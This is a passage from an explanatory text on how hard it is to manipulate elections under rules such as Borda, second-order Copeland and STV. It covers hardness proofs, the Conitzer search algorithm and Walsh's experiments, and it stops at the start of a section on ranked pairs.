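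In the hardness proof for *k*-approval, the manipulator has more points to hand out than there are harmless candidates, so she has to let some rivals into the tie. Her target then wins only if the drawn ballot ranks it above all of them, so she wants to choose rivals such that few voters rank any of them above the target. Finding a large enough group with few such voters is an NP-complete problem about networks, which Aziz and colleagues translate into an election.

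They also measured how often the kind of random tie-breaking changes the manipulator's best ballot. They generated about 420,000 Borda elections from four statistical models, with 3 to 128 candidates and at most 129 voters, and searched for the best ballot by brute force. About 12,400 of the elections had more than one winner before the tie-break. In all but 156 of these, the same ballot was best under both kinds of random tie-breaking. NP-hardness therefore hinders manipulation in very few of the Borda elections in this sample.

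### A tie-breaking rule built to be hard

A tie-breaking rule that runs in polynomial time can make easy voting rules hard to manipulate. Obraztsova and colleagues constructed one that depends only on which candidates have tied. Some candidates stand for the clauses of a 3-SAT formula, and every variable has two candidates, one for "true" and one for "false". The rule treats the tied candidates as a formula and a choice of true or false for each variable. If the choice makes the formula true, the target wins. Otherwise, the first tied candidate in a fixed order wins.

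Checking this takes little time, but finding the right tie means solving the formula. In the Borda proof, the other voters' scores let the manipulator choose only which candidate of each pair joins the tie. Manipulating Borda, Copeland or maximin is NP-hard with this tie-breaker. Manipulating plurality isn't, because only her first place affects who ties, and she can try each candidate there. If the tie-breaker also depends on the ballots, even plurality can be hard to manipulate.

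Nobody would adopt such a rule for a real election. Obraztsova and colleagues left open which natural tie-breakers have the same effect. Second-order Copeland is one such tie-breaker for Copeland elections.

### Ballots that leave candidates out

Many real elections let voters rank only some of the candidates, and most voters do so. In Ireland's 1992 general election, the Dublin North constituency had 12 candidates and 43,941 voters. Half of the voters ranked four or fewer candidates, and only 8.3 per cent ranked them all. Narodytska and Walsh report these figures in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, where they asked whether short ballots help a manipulator.

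Under STV, ties do not change the answer. If a ballot that ranks only some of the candidates elects the target, the manipulator can complete it by adding the target, if she left it out, and then the remaining candidates in any order. The completed ballot still elects the target, because the added part counts only after all the candidates she originally ranked have been eliminated, and then it can only help the target.

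The difficulty of manipulating Borda depends on how short ballots are scored. If the first candidate gets full points and unranked candidates get none, manipulators should rank only the candidate they want to elect. This makes manipulation easy for coalitions too, although with complete ballots it is NP-hard for two manipulators. The French Academy gave up the Borda count partly because voters had learned to shorten their lists. The Irish Green Party elects its chair with a version that removes this advantage. A voter who ranks *k* candidates gives *k* points to the first, *k* − 1 to the second and so on, so a ballot with one name gives that candidate only one point. Manipulating this version is NP-hard for two manipulators.

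Under Copeland, a short ballot can succeed where no complete ballot would. Suppose three voters cast a b c d, b c a d and d c a b, and the manipulator wants d to win, with ties going to d. Among the other three candidates, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 votes to 1. If she ranks only d, she turns d's three defeats into ties and leaves the cycle unchanged. Every candidate then has a Copeland score of 0, and d wins on the tie-break. With a complete ballot, she has to rank one of a, b and c above the other two. That candidate keeps its win and turns its defeat into a tie, so its score is 1 and d loses. The problem remains easy because Greedy-Manipulation needs only one change, which is to stop as soon as no rival has a higher score than the target.

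Voters may also want to rank two candidates as equal anywhere on the ballot. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) shows that allowing such ties raises the complexity of manipulation from P to NP-complete for some rules and makes manipulation easier for others.

### The smallest lie

Finding the smallest successful lie is easy under scoring rules and hard under Copeland and maximin when we measure a lie by how many pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Obraztsova and Elkind show that the same holds when we add up how many places each candidate has moved, or count only the largest move. The problem is also easy for Bucklin under all three measures. In the example above, the smallest successful lie is b c a d, which puts one pair in the wrong order.

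The safe-places method also works for scoring rules and Bucklin. Once the manipulator fixes the target's place, each rival has a list of safe places. The manipulator must then assign each rival to a different safe place so that the total distance from the rivals' true places is as small as possible. This is a standard matching problem with a fast algorithm.

Maximin has no such list, because whether a place is safe for a rival depends on which candidates rank above that rival. In the hardness proof, the manipulator has to put at least one suitable "blocker" above each dangerous rival. If she only wants to win, she can move all the blockers up. If she also wants the smallest possible lie, she has to find the fewest blockers that cover all the rivals. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so finding the smallest lie is NP-hard too. Under the first two measures, unless P equals NP,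 no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a lie within a certain factor of the smallest, where the factor grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

### Knowing that a ballot exists without finding it

The rules that Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed, under which deciding is easy but finding the ballot is not, rest on the Borodin–Demers theorem of 1976. The theorem needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, which holds if factoring is hard. It provides a collection of solvable logical formulas that a fast program can recognise, although no fast program can find solutions for all of them. Under the constructed rules, the election encodes such a formula and the manipulator's ballot serves as a proposed solution. For logical formulas in general, a program that decides whether a formula is solvable can also be used to find a solution, by fixing the variables one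 at a time and checking after each whether the formula is still solvable. The manipulator generally can't use this method, because the manipulation problem, as defined, doesn't cover half-filled ballots. An organiser who wants to help a candidate by adding or removing voters can use it, because each change leaves another complete election to check. Under every voting rule, a fast way to decide whether he can succeed therefore also gives him a fast way to find the voters to add or remove.

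## How was the first rule proved hard to manipulate?

In the 1989 paper that introduced Greedy-Manipulation, Bartholdi and colleagues also proved that the manipulation problem is NP-complete for second-order Copeland. According to Menton and Singh (2011), *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, this was the first such proof for a rule whose winner can be computed quickly. The proof turns a logical formula into a tournament and then the tournament into ballots.

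### The rule and its use in chess

Second-order Copeland elects the candidate with the highest Copeland score. It breaks ties by the second-order score, which is the sum of the Copeland scores of the opponents a candidate has beaten. In a tie, beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

In a round-robin chess tournament, where everyone plays everyone, the players correspond to candidates and the games to pairwise contests. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, calls its version of the tie-break the Sonneborn-Berger score. Under FIDE's *Play-Off and Tie-Break Regulations* (2024), a player's score is the sum of the final scores of the opponents she beat, plus half the final scores of those she drew with. FIDE (2026) kept the score but changed how it treats unplayed games.

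In the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, FIDE settled a tie for first place with a playoff. If nobody tied for first, Sonneborn-Berger was the first criterion for separating players lower down. Sonneborn-Berger can also decide first place. In the second-tier event at Wijk aan Zee, whose winner earns a place in the following year's top event, the Tata Steel Chess Tournament's *Tiebreak regulations* for 2026 break a tie for first by the games between the tied players and then by Sonneborn-Berger.

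### How ranking one candidate higher can help a rival

Suppose six voters cast these ballots, and a seventh voter's true ranking is b c a d:

- b a d c (two voters)
- a c b d (two voters)
- c b a d
- d c b a

In these six ballots, b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b, each by 4 votes to 2. Both a and b beat d by 5 to 1. One more ballot can't change any of these results. But c and d are tied 3 to 3, so the seventh ballot can affect the outcome only through which of these two it ranks higher. The table counts one point per win, which gives the same result here as full Copeland scores.

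| Seventh ballot | Wins of a, b, c, d | Second-order scores of the tied candidates | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| b c a d (truthful) | 2, 2, 2, 0 | a 2, b 2, c 2 | a, on the alphabetical tie-break |
| b d c a | 2, 2, 1, 1 | a 2, b 3 | b |

Candidate b has beaten d but not c. If the voter truthfully ranks c above d, d has one fewer win, so b's victory over d is worth one point less and a wins. She can elect her favourite, b, only by ranking d, her last choice, above c, her second choice.

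If the second-order score only breaks ties, the manipulator can always safely rank the target first, so the difficulty lies in ordering the other candidates. Suppose some ballot elects the target, and the manipulator moves the target to the top without changing the order of the others. If this changes the result of any contest, the target's Copeland score rises and no one else's does, so the target now wins without a tie.

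### The formula

The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT. A formula contains variables such as x1 and x2, each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as ¬x1, which is true when x1 is false. A clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is. The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

In the version called 3,4-SAT, the three literals of a clause come from three different variables, and every variable appears in exactly four clauses. Tovey, one of the three authors, had shown in 1984 that the problem remains NP-complete with these restrictions. Menton and Singh illustrate the proof with a formula of the smallest possible size:

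- C1: x1 or x2 or x3
- C2: x1 or ¬x2 or x3
- C3: ¬x1 or ¬x2 or x3
- C4: x1 or x2 or ¬x3

There are eight ways to choose the truth values. Each clause rules out one of them, so four choices make the whole formula true.

### The tournament

Bartholdi and colleagues turn the formula into a tournament with these candidates:

- the target, t
- one candidate for each clause
- two candidates for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation
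- 30 fillers for each clause and one balancing candidate, who are there only to adjust the scores.

Every contest has a fixed result except the one between each variable and its negation. A clause candidate beats the three literals in its clause and loses to all the others. Whatever happens in the open contests, the fixed results guarantee the following:

- The target and all the clause candidates tie for the highest Copeland score, so the second-order score decides the election.
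- The target's second-order score never changes. The only literals it beats are x1 and ¬x1, and one of these always gains the point from the contest between them.
- Before the open contests, every clause candidate's second-order score is exactly three points below the target's.
- Every other candidate has a much lower second-order score.

Most of the work in the paper's appendix goes into making the gap exactly three points for every clause. A literal that appears in many clauses has lost to many clause candidates, so beating it adds fewer points. Without a correction, clauses with common literals would start with a larger gap.

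The fillers provide the correction. Half of them have one more win against other fillers than the other half. Each clause candidate has 26 fillers assigned to it and beats 13 of them, along with all the fillers not assigned to it. If its literals are worth less, more of those 13 come from the stronger half. No literal appears in more than four clauses, so the handicap is never more than 13 points, and 13 victories are enough to cancel it. The target beats the balancing candidate and the clause candidates don't, which then sets the gap to three.

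### The three missing points

A clause candidate's own contests are all decided, but its second-order score still rises by one point each time one of the three literals it has beaten wins its open contest. It therefore ties with the target only if all three win.

Bartholdi and colleagues treat the loser of each open contest as true and the winner as false. If x1 loses to ¬x1, for example, then x1 is true. A clause candidate therefore catches up with the target exactly when all three of its literals are false, making the clause false.

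The candidate for C2 has beaten x1, ¬x2 and x3. If x1 is false, x2 is true and x3 is false, then x1 beats ¬x1, ¬x2 beats x2, and x3 beats ¬x3, so C2's candidate gains three points and ties with t. If instead x1 is true and the other two variables are false, x1 and ¬x2 lose and x3 wins, so C2's candidate gains one point and stays two behind t.

| Clause candidate | Literals it beat | Points behind t if only x2 is true | Points behind t if only x1 is true |
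|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 | x1, ¬x2, x3 | 0 | 2 |
| C3 | ¬x1, ¬x2, x3 | 1 | 1 |
| C4 | x1, x2, ¬x3 | 2 | 2 |

Each clause candidate trails the target, t, by one point for every true literal in its clause. So t wins alone if and only if every clause has at least one true literal. A method for deciding whether t can win would also decide whether the formula can be made true.

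t needs every clause to contain a literal that loses its open contest, so the loser must count as true for the formula as written. Menton and Singh instead count the winner as true when they retell the proof.

This part of the proof alone gives a result about chess. Suppose the members of a team want to arrange their games in the last round of a tournament so that a particular teammate wins on the tie-break. The general problem of finding suitable results is NP-complete, even when each player has at most one game left.

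### Turning the tournament into ballots

The proof applies to an election only if some set of ballots produces exactly these contest results. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) had already shown that majorities can form any pattern. Bartholdi and colleagues also needed every decided contest to have a margin of two votes and every open contest to be an exact tie.

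For example, with three candidates, suppose there is one ballot for each of the six possible rankings, a b c, b c a, c a b, c b a, a c b and b a c, so that every contest is tied 3 to 3. Changing the one ballot that ends in b a, from c b a to c a b, makes a beat b by 4 votes to 2. No other contest changes, because a and b were next to each other on the ballot. Changing a c b to a b c then makes b beat c as well.

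With more candidates, including every ranking would take far too many ballots. But if the number of candidates *N* is odd, a theorem about graphs provides a short list of *N*(*N* − 1) ballots. The list contains the exact reverse of every ballot, so every contest is a tie. Each ordered pair of candidates also fills the last two places of some ballot, so any contest can be decided by two votes by swapping the last two candidates on one ballot. If the number of candidates is even, the proof adds a dummy candidate and deletes it at the end.

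A shorter list of ballots is enough if each contest only has to have the right winner. Larson, Matteo and Shelah credit Stearns with a construction that needs only as many voters as candidates. For the proof, though, a polynomial number of ballots is enough, because a reduction only has to run in polynomial time.

### Why the manipulator faces 2^*n* outcomes

The manipulator now adds her ballot. It can't overturn a lead of two votes, so it can't change the decided contests. In each tied contest, the candidate she ranks higher wins.

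A ballot can't rank three candidates in a circle, so if the open contests were a against b, b against c and c against a, she couldn't make each candidate win one. In this election, each literal has only one open contest, so she can order each pair as she likes and list the pairs one after another. With *n* variables, this gives 2^*n* possible sets of results, one for every choice of truth values. Her other choices on the ballot don't matter.

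She can't settle the pairs one at a time, as Greedy-Manipulation would, because each variable appears in four clauses. In the example, ranking ¬x1 above x1 makes x1 true, which stops C1, C2 and C4 from catching up but gives C3 a point. Whether this is a good choice depends on x2 and x3.

Three variables give only eight sets of results, which she could check by hand, but 60 variables give about 10^18. Such a formula has 80 clauses and turns into an election with 2,602 candidates and about 6.8 million ballots. That election is still manageable in size by comparison, although it has far more candidates than any ordinary one.

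### Can she gain by lying?

So far, the proof concerns whether the manipulator can elect t. She could succeed and still not gain by lying, because the manipulation problem doesn't include her preferences. *Improved Heuristic for Manipulation of Second-order Copeland Elections* (Lasisi and Lasisi, 2017) gives an example with seven voters and four candidates. One voter's true ranking is c d a b. If she votes truthfully, d wins on the second-order score. If she casts a c d b instead, a wins, which is worse for her because she prefers d to a.

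Bartholdi and colleagues close the gap by choosing the manipulator's true ranking, which puts t first, then C1, then the three literals that C1 has beaten, then everyone else. Ties in the second-order score go to C1 first, then to the other clause candidates, then to t.

If she votes truthfully, she ranks these three literals above their negations, so all three win their open contests. C1 gains three points, ties with t and wins the tie-break. She prefers only t to C1, so a lie can help her only if it elects t, and such a lie exists exactly when the formula can be made true. Deciding whether this voter can gain by lying is therefore NP-complete as well.

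Both results hold whether the second-order score only breaks ties, as in chess, or decides the election by itself.

### Which fairness properties the rule keeps

An artificial rule that is hard to manipulate would be of little use if nobody wanted to elect anyone with it. Second-order Copeland has several properties that people usually want from a voting rule:

- It is anonymous: it doesn't matter who cast which ballot.
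- It is neutral: it treats all candidates alike.
- It always elects a candidate who beats every other candidate in pairwise contests, if there is one. Such a candidate is called a Condorcet winner.
- It never elects a candidate if every voter prefers some other candidate to it. This is the Pareto property.

The Pareto property holds because, if everyone ranks x above y, then x does at least as well as y against every third candidate and also beats y. So x has a higher Copeland score.

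In 1976, Gärdenfors proved that any rule with the first three properties can be manipulated, even if it can return several winners. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires a single winner, so Bartholdi and colleagues add a fixed order of the candidates to break any remaining ties. The rule is then no longer neutral, because the order favours some candidates, but it keeps the other three properties and has no dictator. Both theorems still apply, so some voters can still gain by lying, but finding a lie that works can be hard.

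### How many elections are hard?

Like any proof of NP-hardness, this one concerns only the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues replied that the impossibility theorems are worst-case results too. This is a fair reply to someone who relies on those theorems, but it gives no reason to expect a typical election to be hard to manipulate. They also suggested looking for fast methods that usually work, and said that finding them would weaken the practical importance of their result.

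Lasisi and Lasisi describe two attempts. The first, which Ramoni Lasisi published in 2016, goes through the manipulator's possible ballots and abandons a ballot early if the target can no longer catch up. It worked on some randomly generated elections, but its performance got worse from eight candidates upwards. According to the 2017 analysis, this is because it still has to go through every possible ballot in the worst case.

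The second method tests random ballots. It needs 738 of them to estimate the share of successful ballots to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a larger error, however many candidates there are. But it counts a ballot as successful if the target has the highest Copeland score, even in a tie, and never computes the second-order score. In the elections of the 1989 proof, the target always ties for the highest Copeland score, so every ballot would count as successful, including those that elect a clause candidate.

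Adding the missing check would not make the method work in these elections. If exactly one choice of truth values makes a formula with 60 variables true, a random ballot elects the target with probability 1 in 2^60, and a sample of 738 ballots will almost certainly contain no ballot that works. Random sampling can find a successful false ballot quickly only when a reasonable share of all ballots would succeed.

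## Why is the single transferable vote hard to manipulate?

Under the single transferable vote, a voter sometimes has to rank another candidate first to get her favourite elected. Suppose seven voters rank the candidates a b c, five rank them b a c and five rank them c b a. The eighteenth voter, the manipulator, truly prefers a b c. When candidates tie for last place, the alphabetically later one is eliminated.

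| Manipulator's ballot | First places of a, b, c | Drops out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c (truthful) | 8, 5, 5 | c | b beats a by 10 to 8 |
| c a b | 7, 5, 6 | b | a beats c by 12 to 6 |

Candidate a survives the first round however the manipulator votes, so ranking a first does not help. In the final, a would lose to b, because the voters who put c first prefer b to a, but would beat c, because the voters who put b first prefer a to c. The only ballots that elect a are therefore the two that rank c, the manipulator's last choice, first. Greedy-Manipulation always starts by ranking the target first, so it would wrongly report that no ballot elects a.

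The same thing can happen under plurality with runoff, but there the manipulator's first place counts in only one elimination, and she has few ballots to try. Under STV, her ballot transfers whenever its top candidate is eliminated, and it can then change the result of another round. Each result she changes affects which ballots transfer, and so which later rounds are close enough for her to change. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the manipulation problem for STV is NP-complete, even with one seat and one manipulator who knows every other ballot.

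### An election made from triples

The proof translates exact cover by 3-sets into an election. Take the list of triples from the first section: {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6}. The first and third together contain each of the elements 1 to 6 exactly once. In the version of the proof that Menton and Singh give, this list becomes an election with 29 candidates:

- the target, t, and a rival, r
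- six element candidates, d1 to d6
- a counting candidate, d0, who limits how many triples the manipulator can choose
- five candidates for each triple. For the first triple they are p1 and p1′, q1 and q1′, and a collector, g1.

The other 1,159 voters cast the ballots below. The table shows only the first triple's candidates in detail.

| First place | Ballots | Where the ballots go next |
|---|---|---|
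| t | 48 | doesn't matter |
| r | 47 | t |
| d0 | 44 | r |
| each of d1 to d6 | 46 | r |
| each of g1 to g4 | 48 | r |
| q1 | 29 | 23 to q1′, 2 each to d1, d2 and d3 |
| q1′ | 29 | 27 to q1, 2 to d0 |
| p1 | 28 | 25 to g1, 2 to p1′, 1 to q1 |
| p1′ | 28 | 25 to g1, 2 to p1, 1 to q1′ |

In the second, third and fourth triples, the p candidates start with 32, 36 and 40 first places and the q candidates with 33, 37 and 41. The additional ballots all go into the largest group in their row.

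Every ballot that doesn't start with t ranks r above t. So t can't gain a vote from the other 1,159 ballots until r drops out, and r starts only one vote behind. If any candidate who passes ballots to r drops out before then, r pulls far ahead and t can't win. Endriss (2009) calls this blocking in the lecture slides *Computational Social Choice*. A list of candidates has to stay in the race so that their ballots don't reach r.

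The collectors are meant to receive the ballots of the p candidates, who all drop out early, so these ballots must rank the collector above r. Menton and Singh leave the collector out of a few of them, which would give r five extra votes for every triple and make the count wrong.

### How one ballot chooses the triples

The p and q candidates of the first triple have the fewest first places, so eliminations begin with them. The manipulator decides what happens by ranking either p1 or p1′ first.

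| | She ranks p1 first | She ranks p1′ first |
|---|---|---|
| First to drop out | p1′, with 28 against 29 for p1 | p1, with 28 against 29 for p1′ |
| Totals after the transfer | p1 31, q1 29, q1′ 30 | p1′ 31, q1 30, q1′ 29 |
| Second to drop out | q1 | q1′ |
| Effect | d1, d2 and d3 gain 2 votes each | d0 gains 2 votes |
| Third to drop out | p1 | p1′ |

In the left column, she chooses the triple {1,2,3}, and its three element candidates rise from 46 votes to 48. In the right column, she leaves the triple out, and d0 gains the votes instead. Whichever of q1 and q1′ survives receives the other's largest group of ballots, which lifts it above 50 votes and keeps it in the race for a long time.

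Her ballot then passes to its second place, where she makes the same choice between p2 and p2′, and so on. After twelve rounds, all eight p candidates and four of the eight q candidates have gone. The position of t now depends on the triples she chose:

| Triples chosen | Votes of d0 | Element candidates below 48 | Next to drop out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 48 | none | r | t |
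| {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} | 48 | d6, with 46 | d6 | r |
| {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6} | 46 | none | d0 | r |

In the first row, r has 47 votes and every other candidate has at least 48. All of r's ballots go to t, who then has 96 votes if the manipulator ranked t fifth. The element candidates drop out next and their ballots also go to t, so nobody can catch up.

In the second row, nobody has rescued d6, so its 46 ballots go to r. The manipulator could add her vote to d6, but that would only tie d6 with r at 47, and the tie-breaking order can be chosen so that r survives. From then on, r has at least 93 votes and t can never have more than 49.

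The third row shows why the proof needs d0. If the manipulator could choose any number of triples, she could cover every element by choosing them all. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), which restates the proof, treats this case separately. Candidate d0 starts with 44 votes, needs 48, and gains two for each triple the manipulator leaves out. She can therefore choose at most two of the four triples. Two triples contain all six elements only if they don't overlap, so t wins only if she chooses an exact cover.

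The winning ballot begins p1 p2′ p3 p4′ t, followed by the others in any order. All four candidates ranked above the target, t, are certain to lose.

For *n* triples and 3*k* elements, the same construction gives 5*n* + 3*k* + 3 candidates. The list with 60 elements and 100 triples from the first section becomes an election with 563 candidates and about 516,000 voters, which a computer can write down quickly. But the manipulator has 2^100, or about 10^30, ways of filling in the first hundred places, and each choice affects which element candidates survive later. In *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012), Davies, Narodytska and Walsh proved that some other rules that eliminate candidates one by one are also hard for a single voter to manipulate.

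### Flaws and lies that are hard to detect

The opening example also shows that STV is not monotone, a well-known flaw. A rule is monotone if ranking the winner higher on a ballot never makes the winner lose. In the example, the ballot c a b elects a, but if the voter moves a up to first place and casts a c b, a loses to b. (The monotonicity condition for Greedy-Manipulation is different and concerns scores.) According to Menton and Singh, Doron and Kronick called STV a "perverse social choice function" in 1977 because of this flaw.

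Bartholdi and Orlin proved that recognising when an STV election violates monotonicity is also NP-complete. They suggested that the flaw might be less threatening because it is hidden and hard to exploit. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that strategists will exploit it, but it is less reassuring for a candidate who loses because some supporters ranked her too high, since she loses whether or not anyone can detect why.

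In *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2014) use the proof for manipulation to study finished elections. They check whether a suspected voter could have had a reason to lie. She could have if some other ranking would have elected a different candidate and places the actual winner above that candidate. In the opening example, suppose a voter cast c a b and a won. Her true ranking might have been a b c, which would have elected b, so she is a possible manipulator.

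Such a finding can't prove that the voter manipulated, because she can always say that c a b is her true ranking. Dey and colleagues suggest that a long record of such findings might still count as evidence. They can check a single suspect in polynomial time under scoring rules and maximin. Under Borda, they can even check a group of any size, although working out how two voters should manipulate is NP-hard. Under STV, checking even a single suspect is NP-complete, so manipulation can be hard to detect as well as to compute.

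### Few candidates or few voters

Bartholdi and Orlin called STV "apparently unique among voting schemes in actual use today" in its computational resistance to manipulation (quoted in Walsh, 2011, *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*). Walsh lists the Irish presidency, the Australian House of Representatives and the Academy Awards among its uses. An earlier comparison by Chamberlin (1985) found STV much harder to manipulate than plurality, Borda and the other common rules. It measured how often manipulation is possible, how many candidates manipulators can elect, how large a coalition they need and how inaccurate their information can be.

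The hardness proof, however, requires two quantities to grow without limit. The first is the number of candidates, *m*, because for any fixed *m* the manipulator can try all *m*! ballots, as Bartholdi and colleagues noted in 1989.

Conitzer and colleagues extend this argument to coalitions whose votes count equally. Only the number of members casting each ballot matters, so a coalition of *k* voters has at most (*k* + 1)^(*m*!) possibilities to check. This is polynomial in *k* for a fixed number of candidates, but the exponent rises from 6 with three candidates to 24 with four, so checking every possibility quickly becomes impractical. The argument fails if votes carry different weights, because it matters who casts which ballot.

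Coleman and Teague point out in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections* that the number of voters also has to grow for manipulation to be hard. If there are only five other voters, they rank at most five candidates first, and the manipulator can add one more. All the other candidates have no votes and drop out before any ballot transfers, which leaves at most six. Once the manipulator has chosen her top candidate, at most 120 orders of the rest can affect the result. Even with a thousand candidates, she would have to try at most 120,000 ballots.

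### A search that branches only when it has to

Trying every ballot is wasteful even when it's possible, because most ballots lead to the same sequence of eliminations. In 2007, Conitzer and colleagues published a much faster search that follows the count round by round and decides each part of the manipulator's ballot only when it affects who is eliminated.

At the start, her vote is free, meaning that the search hasn't yet assigned it to anyone. In each round the search looks at who would drop out without her vote. Call this candidate x. There are two possibilities:

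1. If x would come last even with her vote, x drops out. Her vote stays free.
2. If her vote would save x, the search branches. In one branch she lets x go, and her vote stays free. In the other she saves x, and the candidate who is now last drops out instead. Her vote then has to stay with x until x drops out, because a ballot can't move on before its top candidate has gone.

If the manipulator lets x be eliminated, the search doesn't need to track which other candidate has her vote, because a vote for anyone but x can't save x.

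In the opening example, c would drop out first, on the tie-break. If the manipulator lets c drop out, b leads a by 10 votes to 7 in the final, and her vote can't change that. If she keeps c in, b drops out and a beats c by 12 to 6. So she can elect a or b but not c, and the search finds this by branching once instead of trying all six ballots.

The search also produces the manipulator's ballot. She ranks the candidates she saves in the order she saves them, then the winner of that branch, then everyone else. In the example she saves c and wants a, so her ballot is c a b.

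The running time follows from the fact that she can never save two different candidates in consecutive rounds. After she has saved x, at least one round passes in which she has no choice. Let T(*k*) be the largest number of steps the search can need when *k* candidates are left and her vote is free, and T₀(*k*) the largest number when her vote is tied to a candidate. Then:

> T(*k*) ≤ 1 + T(*k* − 1) + T₀(*k* − 1)
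> T₀(*k*) ≤ 1 + T(*k* − 1)

The first line counts the current step and the two branches. In the second line there is only one way to continue, and in the worst case the saved candidate drops out at once and frees her vote. Inserting the second line into the first gives

> T(*k*) ≤ 2 + T(*k* − 1) + T(*k* − 2).

Apart from the 2, this is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. They grow by a factor that approaches (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. If she could choose freely in every round, the factor would be 2.

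Each step only counts and transfers ballots, so with *n* voters the running time is of the order of *n* × 1.62^*m*, as long as there are no more candidates than voters. For 20 candidates, 1.62^20 is about 15,500, which leaves out a constant factor; the recurrence allows at most 28,655 steps. Trying every ballot would take 20! counts, or about 2.4 × 10^18. The search is still exponential, as expected for an NP-complete problem, but a laptop can finish it almost at once with 20 candidates.

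Conitzer and colleagues also show that the bound is tight for their method. Suppose one voter ranks candidate 1 first, two voters rank candidate 2 first, three rank candidate 3 first, and so on, and each of these ballots transfers to the last candidate, *m*, when its first choice is eliminated. If ties favour the lower number, the manipulator can save candidate 1 by bringing it level with candidate 2, but candidate 1 then trails candidate 3 and is eliminated in the next round. She can delay each candidate's elimination by exactly one round, so the search branches as often as the recurrence allows. Candidate *m* wins in every branch because it collects every transferred ballot.

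In most elections the search should be far quicker. It branches only if a single vote can save the candidate in last place, which requires the two lowest candidates to be almost level. Conitzer and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen even twice in a count with thousands of voters. If it happens at most once, the search takes little longer than counting the votes.

### Walsh's experiments

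Toby Walsh tested how long the search takes in practice, publishing a first report in 2009 and the fullest one in 2011. He only wanted to know whether one particular candidate could win, so he changed the method to abandon a branch as soon as that candidate is eliminated and to stop as soon as it finds a ballot that makes the candidate win.

To compare the two versions, Walsh generated elections with equal numbers of voters and candidates, and drew each voter's ranking at random from all possible rankings. He ran both versions on an ordinary desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 processor.

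| Voters and candidates | Original search: mean steps | Time | Walsh's version: mean steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59 | 0.03 s | 13 | 0.01 s |
| 32 | 570 | 0.6 s | 55 | 0.1 s |
| 64 | 14,676 | 33 s | 963 | 3 s |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 109 min | 159,221 | 3 min |

For the main experiments he varied the two numbers separately, usually in powers of two up to 128, and generated 1,000 elections for each combination. He picked the target at random and broke ties in the manipulator's favour. He also varied where the votes came from:

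- In the urn model, a ranking that one voter has drawn becomes more likely for the next. Walsh set it so that the second voter had a 50 per cent chance of copying the first.
- In single-peaked elections, voters' preferences follow a line, like those over tax rates in the first section. He also tried the reverse, in which voters like a candidate more the further it lies from the one they like least.
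- For one set of real votes, he used the rankings that ten teams of scientists gave to 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft.
- For another, he used ten votes on three candidates from a hiring committee at the University of California at Irvine.

The search was quick in almost every case. Walsh's fitted curve for the number of steps grew by a factor of 1.008 per additional candidate with random rankings, and by 1.001 in the urn model. The worst-case factor is 1.62, which compounds to more than 10^26 over 128 candidates.

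These two factors make the problem look easier than it is when the number of voters grows with the number of candidates. In the table, Walsh's version needed 165 times as many steps with 128 voters and 128 candidates as with 64 of each, or about 8 per cent more per additional candidate. At smaller sizes, the increase per candidate was between 9 and 10 per cent. This growth is clearly exponential, but much slower than in the worst case.

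The manipulator had a substantial chance of electing the target only when there were few voters and few candidates. Walsh's figures even overstate her influence, because a randomly chosen target sometimes wins without her help. With many voters and many candidates, the search took a lot of computation, but she almost never had a ballot that would elect the target. Computation was therefore an obstacle mostly in elections she could not have manipulated anyway.

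Walsh had expected the pattern found in many NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT. Their hard cases are concentrated where the chance that a solution exists falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and this fall gets steeper as the problems grow. In the STV elections the chance fell gradually, as it does in some problems in P. He saw the same pattern with coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot. A coalition about as large as the square root of the number of other voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, but the hardest searches involved smaller coalitions with little chance of success.

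In his first report, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), Walsh conjectured that the problem may be easy for a single manipulator in any STV election with a hundred or fewer voters and candidates. None of the millions of elections he tested had taken more than a few minutes. The conjecture is compatible with Bartholdi and Orlin's proof because the elections in the proof are larger, with 1,160 voters even in the one made from four triples. But sampling can't establish a claim about every election of a given size, since a random draw is very unlikely to produce an election as carefully balanced as those in the proof.

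Walsh's experiments with real votes provide limited evidence about large elections. To simulate more than ten voters, he drew repeatedly from the same ten rankings. To add candidates, he copied the existing ones and let each voter order the copies at random. In the largest elections based on the hiring committee's votes, most candidates are therefore copies of three people. These experiments show that the search works well with near-identical candidates, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a real election with a hundred different ones.

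*Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) addresses a related problem, calculating the margin of victory under instant-runoff voting, which is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. This problem is also NP-hard, but an algorithm from 2011 had already solved it for all but one of 25 elections in the United States. The 2015 algorithm found the exact margin in 1.5 seconds for one real election, where earlier estimates had been off by 62 and 254 votes, and in 0.02 seconds for another.

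A single manipulator also cannot change the winner when the margin is two or more ballots, so she can elect only the candidate who would win anyway.

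## Which other rules are hard to manipulate?

When Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm surveyed the field in 2003, second-order Copeland and STV were the only established rules known to be hard for a single voter to manipulate. Researchers have since shown that ranked pairs, Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule are hard too. They have also built hard rules by combining easy ones.

### Ranked pairs

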